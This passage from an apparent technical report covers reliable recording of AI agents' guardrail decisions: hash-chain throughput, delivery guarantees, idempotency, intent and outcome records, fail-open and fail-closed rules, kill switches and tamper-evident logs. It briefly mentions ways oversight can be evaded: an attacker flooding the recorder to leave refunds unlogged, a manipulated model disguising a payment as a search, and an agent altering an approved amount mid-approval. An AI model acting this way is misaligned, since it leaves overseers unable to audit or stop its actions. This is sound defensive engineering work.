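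Flush speed also varies between machines. Writing and flushing one line to an ordinary file took 0.09 milliseconds on Shaw's laptop, whereas Beshane measured about 4 milliseconds per durable record. Different drives and operating systems may account for the gap. But a very fast flush can also mean that the drive confirms writes while the data is still in a volatile cache, so an operator who measures one should find out why it is so fast before relying on it.

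A limit of 77 records a second is more than many agents need. It allows 6.6 million decisions a day, and a refund agent that makes one decision every two seconds would use less than 1% of that capacity. The delay is also small compared with the seconds a language model often takes to choose its next action. At 20 decisions a second, half of Shaw's requests got an answer within 28 milliseconds.

The usable limit is lower than 77, because queues grow before a system is full. In five runs, one customer's decision point sustained between 19.4 and 63.9 decisions a second, with a median of 58.5, while answering 99% of requests within half a second. The guardrail service in the earlier example of a stalled collector produced 500 records a second, so it would need nine chains at Shaw's median rate. It would also need more powerful hardware, because 16 chains on the laptop handled only 215 records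 a second in total.

### Raising the limit

How long each record holds the lock sets the limit for a chain, so shortening that time raises the limit. The modelled rows below start from Shaw's 13 milliseconds and add or subtract the relevant times. Nobody has built and tested the versions in those rows.

| Design | Lock held per record | Records per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested, one chain | 13.0 ms | 77 | Measured |
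| Asynchronous commit, which can lose records | 10.4 ms | 96 | Measured |
| Group commit after releasing the lock | About 10.4 ms | About 96 | Modelled |
| One exchange with the database instead of four | About 9.7 ms | About 103 | Modelled |
| Group commit and one exchange | About 7.1 ms | About 140 | Modelled |
| Database 3 ms further away per exchange | About 25 ms | About 40 | Modelled |
| Standby that adds 3 ms to each commit | About 16 ms | About 62 | Modelled |
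| Sixteen chains on the same laptop | – | 215 in total | Measured |

With group commit, several records share one flush, and each caller gets its answer only after the flush that covers its record. The rule still holds, because a crash before the flush destroys only records of decisions that nobody has received. PostgreSQL's commit_delay setting makes the database pause briefly so that more transactions can join a flush. Group commit can't speed up a single chain in Shaw's design, because the program holds the lock for each record until its commit is complete, so the next record can't join the flush. The program would have to release the lock before the flush, as Shaw suggests.

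Group commit would help Beshane's system far more. If ten records shared each flush of about 4 milliseconds, the system could store around 2,200 records a second instead of 242. With a hundred records per flush, it could store nearly 13,000. These figures are also modelled, using simple arithmetic, and they assume that enough requests arrive together to fill each group. A refund request that arrived alone would still wait for its own flush.

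Using more chains avoids the shared lock. Four customers with separate chains and decision points completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one, even though they shared the laptop. An operator could also split one busy customer's records across several chains and periodically join them under a common hash. This would make the records more complicated to check, and the chains alone would no longer show which of two decisions in different chains came first.

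Moving the database closer to the decision point adds no complexity, and it is easy to place the two far apart by accident. If they are in different data centres, each exchange between them might take 3 milliseconds longer. Four exchanges under the lock would then add 12 milliseconds and roughly halve the limit. It is better to keep the database near the decision point and put a standby in the second data centre, because the record then travels between sites only once per commit and survives the loss of either site.

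Real systems may well do worse than the modelled rows. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to every exchange, the same kind of arithmetic gave a maximum of 2.5 decisions a second, but clients received 1.09. With 500 milliseconds added, the maximum was 0.5 and clients received 0.12. The arithmetic leaves out the other database queries in each decision and the requests that time out while waiting for the lock, and both matter more as the database gets slower.

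## Delivering records without losing or duplicating them

After the decision point has safely stored a record, the record often still has to be sent elsewhere, for instance to a central log that auditors can search. The agent's account of what it did afterwards has to get there too. Networks lose both messages and the replies that confirm them, so every sender needs a rule for what to do when no reply comes.

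### Three delivery guarantees

Many companies use Apache Kafka, open source software that can keep copies of each stream of records on several servers, to move records between systems. Its design documentation defines three delivery guarantees. At-most-once delivery may lose a record but never repeats one. At-least-once delivery may repeat a record but never loses one. Exactly-once delivery processes each record exactly once.

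Suppose the decision point sends the record of the 450-dollar refund to the central log, the log stores it, and the network loses the acknowledgement. The sender receives no reply, just as it would if the record had never arrived. The table shows how many copies the log ends up with, assuming any second attempt succeeds.

| Guarantee | What happens after the silence | Copies if only the reply got lost | Copies if the record got lost |
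|---|---|---|---|
| At most once | The sender gives up | 1 | 0 |
| At least once | The sender tries again | 2 | 1 |
| Exactly once | The sender tries again, and the log discards any repeat | 1 | 1 |

An oversight log needs at-least-once delivery as a minimum, because an auditor can remove a duplicate but can't recreate a missing record. The guarantee holds only while the sender keeps its copy of the record and keeps trying to send it. A program that retries from a queue in memory doesn't guarantee at-most-once, at-least-once or exactly-once delivery, since it can send some records twice and lose others when the queue overflows.

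### Why both sides can't be certain

More confirmations don't solve the problem. The standard illustration is the two generals problem, which a note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem* calls the Chinese Generals Problem. Two generals must agree whether to attack or retreat, but their messengers might never arrive, and a general who attacks alone will lose. One sends "attack at dawn" and waits for a confirmation. The other confirms but can't know whether the confirmation arrived, so wants that confirmed too, and so on.

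No finite exchange of messages is enough. Suppose some plan guaranteed that the generals always act together, and that they attack if every messenger arrives. Take the shortest such plan. The general who sends its last message can't tell whether it arrived, so he must attack either way. The other general must then also attack either way, so the last message makes no difference. The generals could leave it out and have a shorter plan, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest.

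Reliable logging is easier than the two generals problem, in which two armies must agree on when to attack a city. The sender needs confirmation that the log has stored a record, but the log doesn't need confirmation that its acknowledgement arrived. The sender can keep resending the record until it receives one acknowledgement, then delete its copy. Shaw points out that storing a record and informing the sender can't be done in a single step, but a designer can make the retries harmless.

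### Recognizing a repeat

In practice, therefore, "exactly once" means that the sender resends records and the receiver discards the duplicates. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. To make a payment idempotent, the agent attaches an idempotency key, and the payment company refuses to pay twice under the same key. The operation ID can serve as this key.

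An operation ID alone is not enough to identify a log record. One refund produces a decision record and later an outcome record, and a log that kept only one record per operation would discard the outcome. The key for each record needs to combine the operation ID, the record type and the attempt number. The log also has to check the key and store the record in one step, for example with a uniqueness rule in the database. Otherwise, two copies that arrive together could both be stored.

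Two records with the same key should have the same content. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) reports a bug in a control system for agents that broke this rule. If the log already held a result for an attempt and a second report gave a different result, the system returned "already recorded" and ignored the contradiction. The system now compares the two results.

The program that runs the agent should create the ID and save it before the first attempt. According to *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026), an ID supplied only by the model can't be relied on to exclude duplicates. An ID derived from the content can also suppress intentional repeats. For example, a customer who returns two identical coffee machines is owed two refunds, but the second could be rejected as a duplicate.

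A key also does nothing if the receiver ignores it. *UndoBench* (2026) tested agents whose acknowledgements got lost, with and without keys on every operation that changed something. Adding keys raised successful recoveries from 65% to 100% for a wire transfer, where the server tracked them, but recoveries stayed at 0% for a service agreement renewal, where the server didn't.

The decision point needs the same treatment as the payment company, because it might reach a different verdict if it evaluated a retried request afresh, for example if a daily limit had been reached since the first attempt. Shaw's client library uses the same key for every attempt at a call, and the decision point answers repeats from its stored copy.

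### Queues and outboxes

A sender may still be retrying a day later, so it needs a copy of each unsent record that survives a crash. A local durable queue can hold these copies. The program writes each record to the queue on its own disk and flushes the write, and a background task sends the record to the central log. The task deletes the local copy only after the central log confirms that it has stored the record durably. After each failed attempt, the task should wait longer before retrying and add a random delay, so that hundreds of senders don't all retry in the same second after an outage.

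This leaves a gap if the program also updates a database. Suppose the shop's software marks an order as refunded and then queues a record of the change. If it crashes between the two steps, the order has changed but there is no record of it. If the software queues the record first, a crash can leave a record of a change that never happened.

With a transactional outbox, the software writes the outgoing record to an extra table, the outbox, in the same database transaction that changes the order, so the database saves both the record and the change or neither. A separate program, the relay, reads the outbox, sends each record and marks it as sent. If the relay crashes after sending a record but before marking it, it sends the record again on restart. Each record is therefore delivered at least once, and the central log still has to discard repeats.

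The transaction can't include a payment at another company. But an outbox can hold both the record and the payment instruction, so the system sends the instruction only after saving the decision to disk. Arslan's system works this way, as do several others the paper reviews.

### What Kafka guarantees

Kafka divides a stream into partitions and keeps copies of each partition, called replicas, on different servers. One replica, the leader, receives new records, and the others copy them from it. The program that sends records, the producer, uses a setting called acks to choose how much confirmation to wait for.

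| Setting | The producer waits for | A record can still disappear if |
|---|---|---|
| acks=0 | Nothing | It never reaches the leader |
| acks=1 | The leader | The leader fails before another replica copies the record |
| acks=all | Every replica that is currently in sync | All of those replicas fail |

Waiting for all replicas to acknowledge a record takes around 10 milliseconds, according to Kafka's documentation. "All" includes only the replicas currently in sync, so if a partition has two replicas and one fails, the producer gets the same acknowledgement even though only one replica has the record. Setting min.insync.replicas to 2 makes Kafka reject the record instead.

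Kafka relies on replicas to protect records rather than flushing each one to disk before acknowledging it, because its designers found that flushing every record could make it 100 to 1,000 times slower. This works well when servers fail one at a time, but if all the replicas share a power supply, one power cut could erase records that Kafka had already acknowledged.

To prevent duplicates, Kafka gives each producer an ID, and the producer numbers its records. If the producer resends a record, Kafka detects the repeated number and stores the record only once. According to Conduktor's *enable.idempotence*, this feature requires acks=all and is on by default only if no other setting conflicts with it. An operator who switches to acks=1 for speed may also lose the protection against duplicates.

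The protection also ends when the producer restarts, because Kafka assigns the producer's ID at startup (AxonOps, *Kafka Idempotent Producer*). If a guardrail crashes, restarts and resends its saved queue, Kafka treats it as a new producer. Kafka also can't recognize a duplicate when the application itself decides to send a record twice, as Kafka's developers explain in wording for the producer's documentation (*ijuma commented on code in PR #19250*). Both cases still require the log's own record keys.

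Kafka's transactions also let a program read records from one stream, process them, and write the results to another, with the results and the program's reading position saved together or not at all. Programs that read those results need the "read_committed" setting, because the default also returns records from cancelled transactions, which an auditor's search tool could count as real decisions.

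Kafka's exactly-once guarantee does not extend to destinations outside Kafka. For those, according to its documentation, exactly-once delivery "generally requires cooperation with such systems". Confluent's *Kafka Message Delivery Guarantees* describes the same limit. A program that copies records from Kafka into an audit database can achieve exactly-once delivery by storing its reading position in that database, in the same transaction as the records. If it saves its position first and crashes before writing the records, it will skip them on restart, even though Kafka still has them.

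Kafka's log compaction option is risky for oversight logs because it only guarantees that it will keep the latest record for each key. If the operator uses the operation ID as the key, compaction can delete the decision and keep only the outcome.

### Why delivery isn't enough

Better delivery software would not remove these limits. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, argued that some functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a connection. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, confirmed every message it delivered, but these confirmations were never very useful to applications. The sending application needed to know whether the receiving computer had acted on the message, and only the program on that computer could report whether it had.

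Their argument also applies to data corrupted in transit. One network at MIT checked every packet on each hop between gateways, the computers that joined its parts, so programmers assumed their data was safe. But one gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million while copying data in its own memory, where no check applied. The errors corrupted source files of an operating system. An oversight log can catch such damage if the program that creates a record also computes its hash, and the final store checks it.

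Reliable links can't replace the check at the ends, but they are still useful. Saltzer and colleagues treat them as a way to improve performance, since a network that loses one message in a hundred forces a lot of retries.

For an agent, the endpoint that matters is the tool. Even a perfect delivery system would show only that the guardrail's permission reached the log, not that the tool acted on it. In Shaw's experiments, some of the recorded decisions never reached a client.

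### Recording the intent and the outcome

The usual remedy is to store one record before each action and another after it. The harness, the software that runs the agent, durably stores an intent record with the operation ID, attempt number and exact arguments just before it calls the payment company. When the call ends, it stores an outcome record with the result and the payment company's reference, but either record can be missing.

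| In the log | What an auditor may conclude | What could settle the rest |
|---|---|---|
| "Allow", but no intent or outcome | The guardrail permitted the refund. Nothing shows that the agent tried to pay it. | The payment company's list |
| Intent, no outcome | The harness was about to pay. It may have paid, or crashed first. | A query to the payment company by operation ID |
| Outcome, no intent | The harness reported a result. Either it skipped the intent record or the log lost it. | The harness's local queue |
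| Intent and outcome | The harness reported this result for this attempt. | The payment reference, if the auditor doubts the harness |
| No record of any kind | Nothing, unless other evidence shows that the log is complete. | The payment company's list |

A refund may have succeeded even if its outcome record is missing, so treating it as failed can lead to paying the customer twice. Authorization depends on the decision record, so a missing intent record doesn't show that the refund was unauthorized. If the harness always stores the intent before making the payment call, and the log is known to be complete for that period, an "allow" decision without an intent supports the conclusion that the harness never attempted the payment.

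### Preventing duplicates doesn't explain what happened

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) measured how much each of these parts contributes. The study took 96 answers from two language models in 24 invented cases and replayed them through a system that runs agents' actions. The actions were adding an alert, updating a ticket, and moving a case from one state to another. Xu injected ten kinds of fault in 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. A separate record on the target's side showed what had happened.

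The full system checked permission, stored an intent in a durable ledger, used keys that the target honoured and, after a crash, queried the target about unfinished actions. Xu compared it with three simpler versions and with versions that each lacked one part. All counts below are per platform.

| Test | Full system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Action repeated after a crash or a replayed request | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each simpler version |
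| Action repeated after a lost or delayed response | 0 of 100 | 66 of 100 in each simpler version |
| Outcome still unknown after a crash that followed the action | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without the query to the target |
| Action took effect but the ledger had no final record | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 without the intent and completion records |
| Successful recovery | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the intent and completion records |

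Auditors can learn the most from the version that didn't query the target. It never repeated an action, because the target still refused repeats, but after every crash it couldn't determine whether the action had taken place. For example, a customer would have received exactly one refund, but the log would never have shown whether it was issued.

In the tests with lost responses, the 34 actions that the simpler versions didn't repeat all changed a case's state. The target accepted such a change only if the case was still in the expected earlier state, so it rejected the second request. A payment service could protect itself similarly by refusing to refund the same order twice.

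The added reliability made the system much slower. On Linux, the full system handled about 42 actions a second, compared with 319 for the simplest version. On Windows, it handled 3, compared with 21. When Xu forced evidence writes to fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved because the system would not mark an action as finished without its evidence.

The zeros probably reflect the experiment's design more than how often real systems fail. Xu built both the system and its target, a small local database that handled keys correctly, and reused the same 96 answers throughout. The two platforms gave identical counts on the main comparisons, which shows that the software behaves consistently but is not an independent replication.

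### Holding the payment until the record is safe

Arslan's system, Janus, controls actions in two ways. For tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools, a proxy in front of the tool holds each call in an outbox and releases it only after the proposal and the verdict are in a signed, hash-chained log. Developers can instead build Janus into the agent's own program, which carries out the action itself once the record is stored.

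The outbox releases each call at least once and records an idempotency key for it, but the proxy doesn't forward the key to the tool. If the tool crashes partway through a release, it may receive the same call again and have no way to detect the duplicate. The log could then correctly show one approved refund when the customer received two.

Arslan tested the design by killing the coordinating process at every step of a set of scenarios, 144 times in one mode and 81 in another. The process always resumed and reached the same outcome as an uninterrupted run. In a longer test, Arslan killed and restarted the log writer 81,033 times without damaging the log. But when Arslan killed the main process during a stream of writes and promoted a backup copy, one of 40 acknowledged writes was lost, and the log still passed verification.

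The median added delay for a controlled step was 5.4 milliseconds with one request at a time, 13.5 with eight and 66 with 256. The tests used a virtual disk that may confirm flushes it hasn't made, so the delay could be longer on real hardware.

An experiment with a real model used 50 invented loan applications and a limit of 5,000 euros. The model approved no loans above the limit when its instructions included it, but approved six when only the guardrail's policy did. An uncontrolled agent paid all six, while Janus refused them. The experiment used the built-in version of Janus, which can't stop a program that ignores a refusal. If a program did ignore one, Arslan notes, the log would show the refusal, and only the payment's own record would show that the money had gone out.

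While designing the experiment, Arslan found that the system could treat a person's approval of 100 as approval of 1,000,000. The system had tied the approval to the attempt rather than the amount, so an agent could change the proposal while the person was deciding. Every record was correct on its own, and the system's audit passed. An operation ID shows which records belong together, but an auditor still has to compare the amounts in them.

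### Counting one refund

The refund agent can hit a timeout, a retry and a restart in one operation, op-7. The guardrail allows a 450-dollar refund, and the harness calls the payment company, which pays. The reply gets lost, so after ten seconds the harness records the outcome as unknown. The relay sends that record to the central log twice because an acknowledgement also got lost, and the log keeps both copies. The harness then retries the payment with op-7 as the key and crashes before an answer arrives. After restarting, it finds an intent without an outcome, queries the payment company about op-7, and confirms that only one payment went through.

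| Row | Time | Record | Attempt | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00:00 | Decision | – | Allow, $450 |
| 2 | 14:00:01 | Intent | 1 | Pay $450, key op-7 |
| 3 | 14:00:11 | Outcome | 1 | Unknown, no reply |
| 4 | 14:00:11 | Outcome | 1 | Unknown, no reply |
| 5 | 14:00:12 | Intent | 2 | Pay $450, key op-7 |
| 6 | 14:01:30 | Outcome | 2 | Succeeded, $450, reference pay-88, found by query |

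Adding up the intents gives 900 dollars, twice the true figure. An auditor can get the right total like this:

1. Merge rows that have the same operation ID, record type and attempt number, after checking that their contents match. Rows 3 and 4 become one, which leaves five records.
2. Count operation IDs to get the number of refunds the agent set out to make, which is one.
3. Count distinct payment references, and add up the amount for each, to get the money paid. Here that is pay-88 and 450 dollars.
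4. List separately any operation whose outcome is still unknown.

The query after the restart has to cover every payment under op-7, not just the latest. Counting one payment per operation ID would be simpler, but it could hide a real double payment. If the payment company had ignored the key, the retry would have produced a second payment, pay-89. The query should then return both references, and the auditor would find 900 dollars paid under one permission for 450.

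A response of "no such payment" may mean that the payment is still in progress, so the harness should record the outcome as unknown and query again later. Payment companies may also delete keys after a while, so a harness that has been down for several days should query before it retries.

Unknown outcomes turn the total into a range. If a month's log shows 40,000 dollars in confirmed refunds and 1,200 dollars with unknown outcomes, the agent paid between 40,000 and 41,200 dollars, provided the log is complete and no unknown operation paid twice. Each reversal needs its own operation ID that refers back to the original operation. In one of Arslan's runs, the system paid out five loans, then took the money back after a later step failed. An auditor would count five payments and five reversals, with a net total of zero.

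## What to do when a record cannot be written

Retries deliver a record only if the sender can keep a copy until the log accepts it. If the sender's disk is full, or the decision point's database is down, there may be nowhere to put the record. The operator then has to choose whether the system fails closed, refusing the action until recording works again, or fails open, letting the action go ahead without its normal record.

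A guardrail may be able to check a refund but not record the result, or it may be unable to check the refund at all. People use the same terms for both failures, and they are easy to confuse. If the decision point stores each record before it answers, the agent gets the same error either way and can't tell which failure occurred. An agent that proceeds after that error may be acting without a check as well as without a record.

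### The case for proceeding

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway that PayPal's developers and applications use to reach language models from several vendors. The gateway rejects a request if it can't evaluate its access rules or finish checking the prompt for sensitive data. PayPal's engineers argue that an access rule that silently stops applying during an outage isn't a rule. But they also argue that "a telemetry outage must never become a traffic outage", so requests continue as normal if the service that collects metrics fails.

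More than 12,000 developers use the gateway, and it carries over 2,000 customer support calls at once. Cutting off those calls because a metrics service had crashed would be hard to justify.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder that must never stall an agent and that follows a similar rule. The agent's machine only adds records to a local file, and other components sign and upload them later. If the recorder has to drop events, the record of that run counts as partial.

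One of the paper's experiments shows why making an agent wait for its records to upload could be a problem. When 314 machines in ten regions uploaded records of agent runs, the central service lost none of them, but it handled only 61.6 requests a second, and the slowest 1% of requests took at least 26.8 seconds. An agent that had to wait for each reply would sometimes have stalled for at least that long.

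Labelling a record as partial helps an auditor, but the label needs detail. NovaFabric recorded every model call and tool call that the tests expected, but its completeness score averaged only 0.652 because it doesn't yet capture some kinds of event. A low score alone therefore doesn't show that an outage destroyed anything.

Developers often attach a recorder to an agent through a hook, a small program that the harness runs at a set moment. In Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*, a hook that runs before a tool call can block it, and one that runs afterwards can log it. Stopping the agent when a logging hook fails achieves less than stopping it when a blocking hook fails, because the logging hook could not have prevented a bad action. Shaw reports that *Enforcement Points for Agents*, a November 2026 internet draft by Liu and Ni, recommends that hooks used only for observation should generally fail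 open, letting the agent continue.

The software company Speakeasy goes further and says that every provider's hooks fail open, including hooks that check for secrets or personal data. That is a sweeping claim from a vendor, but it gives operators a reason to test the product they use. If its hooks do fail open, an operator who wants refunds to stop when logging stops has to put the recorder where payments can't bypass it.

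### How PayPal lost records and what it changed

The gateway originally sent usage records in the background through an in-memory queue. It silently lost records when the queue was full, retries ran out, a server shut down, or a client disconnected before the final usage figures arrived.

PayPal moved the record to the access log of Envoy, the proxy program that all the gateway's traffic passes through. Envoy writes an entry even if the gateway rejects the request or the decision-making service is down. That service adds details such as the user, the model and the cost. The entries go to the machine's disk, and another program forwards them, retrying if necessary. The final store removes duplicates using an ID that Envoy generates, because a client that could choose its own ID could make its records look like duplicates.

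The new design also had a bug. Envoy discards details added by another service unless its configuration lists them, so every column that depended on those details was empty. Only a test with a real copy of Envoy revealed this. Without that test, PayPal could have logged every request without recording any user's name.

The new log can still lose records, but Sasidharan and colleagues can now put a limit on the loss. A proxy crash can destroy the entries made since the last flush, which happens every few seconds, and the failure of a whole machine can destroy a few seconds of records that it hasn't forwarded. In the paper's benchmark, each of two instances handled about 1,130 requests a second. At that rate, with flushes three seconds apart, an instance that crashed just before a flush would lose about 3,400 records. That is probably acceptable to a company that uses the records to charge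 departments for their AI use, but it might not be to an auditor looking for one particular refund.

PayPal's gateway still lets requests proceed when it fails to write a usage record. PayPal improved its logging by writing the records to a more reliable place. Any operator can do the same before deciding whether to refuse requests it cannot record or let them proceed.

### The case for refusing

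Suppose the agent pays a 450-dollar refund while the log is down, and the customer turns out to be a fraudster. The payment company can confirm the payment, but not which version of the refund policy applied, whether the guardrail checked the daily limit, or who approved the refund. An investigator can't determine whether the guardrail failed or never received the request, so the operator doesn't know what to fix. An employee who approved the refund properly can't prove it.

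Failing open also gives people a reason to break the log. An attacker could fill the disk or flood the recorder, then request refunds that would leave no record. If the system fails closed, the same attack hurts the shop by stopping all refunds, but someone will notice.

Refusing to act without a record would also have shortened some past logging gaps. OpenAI's audit log lost one service's events for at least 81 days before a customer reported the problem. If that service had refused to make any change it couldn't record, customers would have started getting errors on the first day, and engineers would probably have found the missing setting within hours. Administrative functions would have been unavailable for that short time.

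The draft standard *An Enforcement-Point Profile for Authorization Receipts* (Schrock, 2026) requires the component that enforces decisions to refuse high-risk actions when it is uncertain, and to issue a receipt for every decision. Another draft, which Shaw reviews, requires a record before any high-risk action runs. Both are individual proposals that no standards body has adopted.

### What refusing costs

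A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a recorder that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 of them. If every action needs a record, every agent stops for those 43 minutes. PayPal reports 99.999% availability for its gateway, which leaves about 26 seconds of downtime a month. If each request also had to wait for a recorder with 99.9% availability, and the two failed independently, downtime would rise to about 44 minutes, roughly a hundred times as long.

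A refund agent that makes one decision every two seconds would refuse about 1,300 requests during 43 minutes of recorder outages, or 0.1% of the month's total. The number could be much higher, because recorders tend to fail when they are busy. If requests arrived at five times the normal rate during the outages, the agent would refuse about 6,500, or 0.5% of the total.

Letting a record go to either of two stores shortens the downtime. If each store is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both are down at once for about 2.6 seconds a month. Real stores often share a network, a power supply or a software bug, so the actual downtime would be longer.

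Too much traffic can have the same effect as an outage. The decision point in Shaw's system accepts at most 64 requests at once and answers any others with an error, without recording them. The client library may retry up to twice after such an error, so one action can produce three requests when the system is busiest, although random delays spread them out. A customer's agents also share a hash chain, so one agent stuck in a loop could stop all the others from acting. Cloudflare's failsafe, meant to avoid leaving out logs, caused a similar overload by sending too many. PayPal's gateway retries a failed model endpoint only once, and only after certain errors, to avoid adding to the load during a vendor's outage.

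Blocking an action because it can't be recorded can do harm. If an agent cancels an order and is then blocked from issuing the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. Some actions are meant to limit damage, such as freezing a stolen account or shutting down a faulty agent, and blocking them lets the damage continue.

### A rule for each class of action

An operator can set different rules for different kinds of record. By contrast, the Linux audit system, which records security events such as access to files, lets an administrator choose which events to record but applies the same failure rule to all of them. When the kernel can't record an event, it can ignore the failure, print a warning (the default) or panic, which halts the machine. Separate settings for a full disk include carrying on, suspending the log and shutting the computer down. A machine set to panic therefore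 halts whether the lost record is of a trivial file access or a payment.

Tracekit, an agent recorder that Ghosh published in September 2026, has a separate rule for each class of tool. As Shaw describes it, Tracekit blocks tools in a "closed" class while the component that signs its records is unreachable. Tools in an "open" class keep running, and the signer later adds a signed record of the gap.

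Ghosh tested Tracekit with the signer down, the network cut and the storage full, among other faults. In a separate crash test, Ghosh killed the process 30 times in each mode. Every call that Tracekit had acknowledged had to be at its stated position in the log, and every other call had to be either in the log or covered by a gap record. Nothing was missing. But after only 30 crashes without a loss, the true loss rate could still be up to about one crash in ten, at 95% confidence. Ghosh also notes that killing a process can't test the period before an asynchronous flush.

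Zagarella (2026) proposes a similar idea for permissions, with requirements that rise with an action's risk. In either case, the class should depend on what the action can do, which a tool's name may not reveal. For example, a tool that runs database queries can look up an order or delete it. The operator should assign the classes in advance instead of letting the model choose, since a manipulated model could describe a payment as a search.

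Any action without a class gets the default, which operators may not have checked. Shaw's system fails open by default, letting actions run even when they cannot be recorded. This default applies even to roles whose policy the system otherwise enforces. A role can be stricter than its organisation's default but not looser. In Shaw's test of fail modes, the roles that never ran an unrecorded action were ones Shaw had set to fail closed. If an operator installed the same software and changed nothing, refunds would go through even when they could not be recorded.

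### Writing a gap marker

In Shaw's system, the client library writes the gap marker for an unrecorded action to a local file and flushes it to disk before letting the action run. It sends the marker to the central log later. Tracekit's signer writes its gap record after the outage, so some other component has to store a note that the action ran until then.

A marker should include the operation ID, the exact arguments, the time and the reason recording failed. It should also state whether the guardrail had checked the action. If the guardrail allowed a search and only the record failed, an auditor may have little to do, but someone may need to review a batch of unchecked searches. If there are too many actions for individual markers, a single marker with a start time, an end time and a count is better than nothing, though it can't show what the agent did.

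If the marker shares a disk with the main log, a full disk can prevent the system from writing either. The operator can reserve space for markers on another disk, but still has to decide in advance what happens if writing the marker there also fails.

It also makes sense to limit how long an agent can run on markers alone. For example, the operator could allow ten minutes or 500 unrecorded searches, whichever comes first, and then refuse further searches. Without a limit, a temporary exception could last for months, as several of the past log losses did. Each marker should also trigger an alert, because a marker that nobody reads until the annual audit won't help end the outage.

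### Refunds, searches and emergency stops

The same 43-minute outage has very different effects on three of the shop's actions.

| | Refund | Product search | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the action waits 43 minutes | The customer gets the money slightly later | The agent can't answer questions | A faulty agent keeps acting |
| If it runs unrecorded | Nobody can review the authorization | Usually little is lost | The exact time and the person responsible may be unclear |
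| Rule | Fail closed, then retry | Fail open with a gap marker | Always proceed, with a marker if possible |
| If the marker fails too | No marker, because the refund doesn't run | Refuse | Proceed, and write an account afterwards |

Refunds should fail closed because customers are used to waiting days for their money, so a 43-minute delay does them little harm. The harness can queue the refused requests and resubmit them when recording resumes. At the median rate that Shaw measured for one customer, 58.5 decisions a second, a backlog of 1,300 would clear in less than half a minute. If the queue is unavailable too, the agent can tell the customer to ask again later, but it shouldn't say that the refund is on its way.

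Searches are more frequent and easier to repeat, and a search of the product catalogue changes nothing. But this rule depends on the data. If a hospital's agent searches patient files, an auditor would want to review the access itself, so those searches should normally fail closed. A doctor treating an emergency may need an exception, with a gap marker and a review soon afterwards.

An emergency stop should never wait for the log. One fault can cause both an emergency and a recorder outage. If the two were unrelated, only about one stop in 1,000 would fall during an outage. But if one emergency in ten came with a failed recorder, a rule requiring stops to be recorded first would block a tenth of stops. An unrecorded stop is also easier to reconstruct than an unrecorded refund, because the agent's activity ends at that point.

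An operator's means of stopping an agent mustn't depend on the component that failed. Shaw's system keeps its kill switches, the flags that an operator uses to stop an agent or a tool, in the same PostgreSQL database as its records. When that database is down, a role that fails closed can't act anyway, but one that fails open would presumably keep running because the decision point can't read the flag. The operator therefore needs another way to stop the agent, such as ending its process or revoking its payment key.

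Restarting the agent is less urgent than stopping it, so the system can block the restart if the record cannot be written. The operator can first record who stopped the agent, when and why, and then refer to that entry in the record of the restart.

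## Making later changes to the log detectable

A record or gap marker can still change after it reaches the log. A week after the 450-dollar refund, someone with access to the database could change 450 to 45 or delete the row. Cryptography can make the change show up when an auditor checks the log, though it can't prevent it. How well this works depends mostly on who holds the keys and hashes that the check relies on.

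### A chain of four records

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed size. With a good one, such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to find two inputs that give the same value. In a hash chain, each hash covers its own record and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is record i, H is the hash function, and ‖ means concatenation. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀.

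SHA-256 values are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy function. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the refund in dollars, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. For the first entry, the previous hash is 0.

| Record | Refund | Stored hash | Hash if someone changes 450 to 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 450 | 182 | 774 |
| 3 | 80 | 737 | 146 |
| 4 | 300 | 216 | 838 |

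For record 2, 31 × 120 + 450 is 4,170, which leaves a remainder of 182 when divided by 997. If someone changes the refund to 45, the auditor calculates 774, which doesn't match the stored hash of 182. Replacing 182 with 774 only moves the failure to record 3, where the auditor now gets 146 instead of 737.

Deleting record 4 causes no failure, because the hashes 120, 182 and 737 are still correct for the three remaining records and don't show that a fourth existed. Shaw's crashed database lost records from the end of its chains in the same way.

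Whoever controls the whole chain can also rewrite it. The formula contains no secret, so the person who changed 450 to 45 can replace every later hash with the values in the last column, and the altered log passes the check. A laptop could do the same to a million real records in seconds. Only someone who had written down the old final hash, 216, could notice that record 4 now ends in 838.

A signature doesn't help if the person rewriting the log also has the signing key. In Zhao's email case, the agent's log was signed and chained, but nobody outside the firm held a checkpoint, a signed statement of the log's length and hash at one moment. The check therefore couldn't rule out a rewritten chain. (A chain also protects a false entry just as well as a true one.)

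### Keys that the machine erases

One remedy is to add a secret that doesn't stay on the machine for long. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, proposed a cheap way to protect entries written before an intruder takes over the logging machine. An earlier version of their work, Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the steps:

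1. The logging machine and a trusted server share a secret key.
2. For each record, the machine extends the hash chain and uses the current key to compute a tag that nobody can produce without that key.
3. The machine hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one.

An intruder who arrives after record 4 finds only the key for record 5. Hashes can't be reversed, so the intruder can't recover the earlier keys to compute a valid tag for an altered record 2. The server still has the first key, so it can derive all the others and check every tag.

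This protects an honest operator against a break-in, but a dishonest operator could keep a copy of the first key and rewrite the whole log without the auditor detecting it. Anyone who obtains a backup or snapshot of the machine containing an old key could likewise rewrite the entries from that key onward. Nothing protects entries written after a break-in, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes.

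Schneier and Kelsey add that a machine with a fast and reliable connection to the server should simply send each record there as it is created. Most agents have such a connection, so erasing keys is probably most useful for records waiting in a local queue during an outage.

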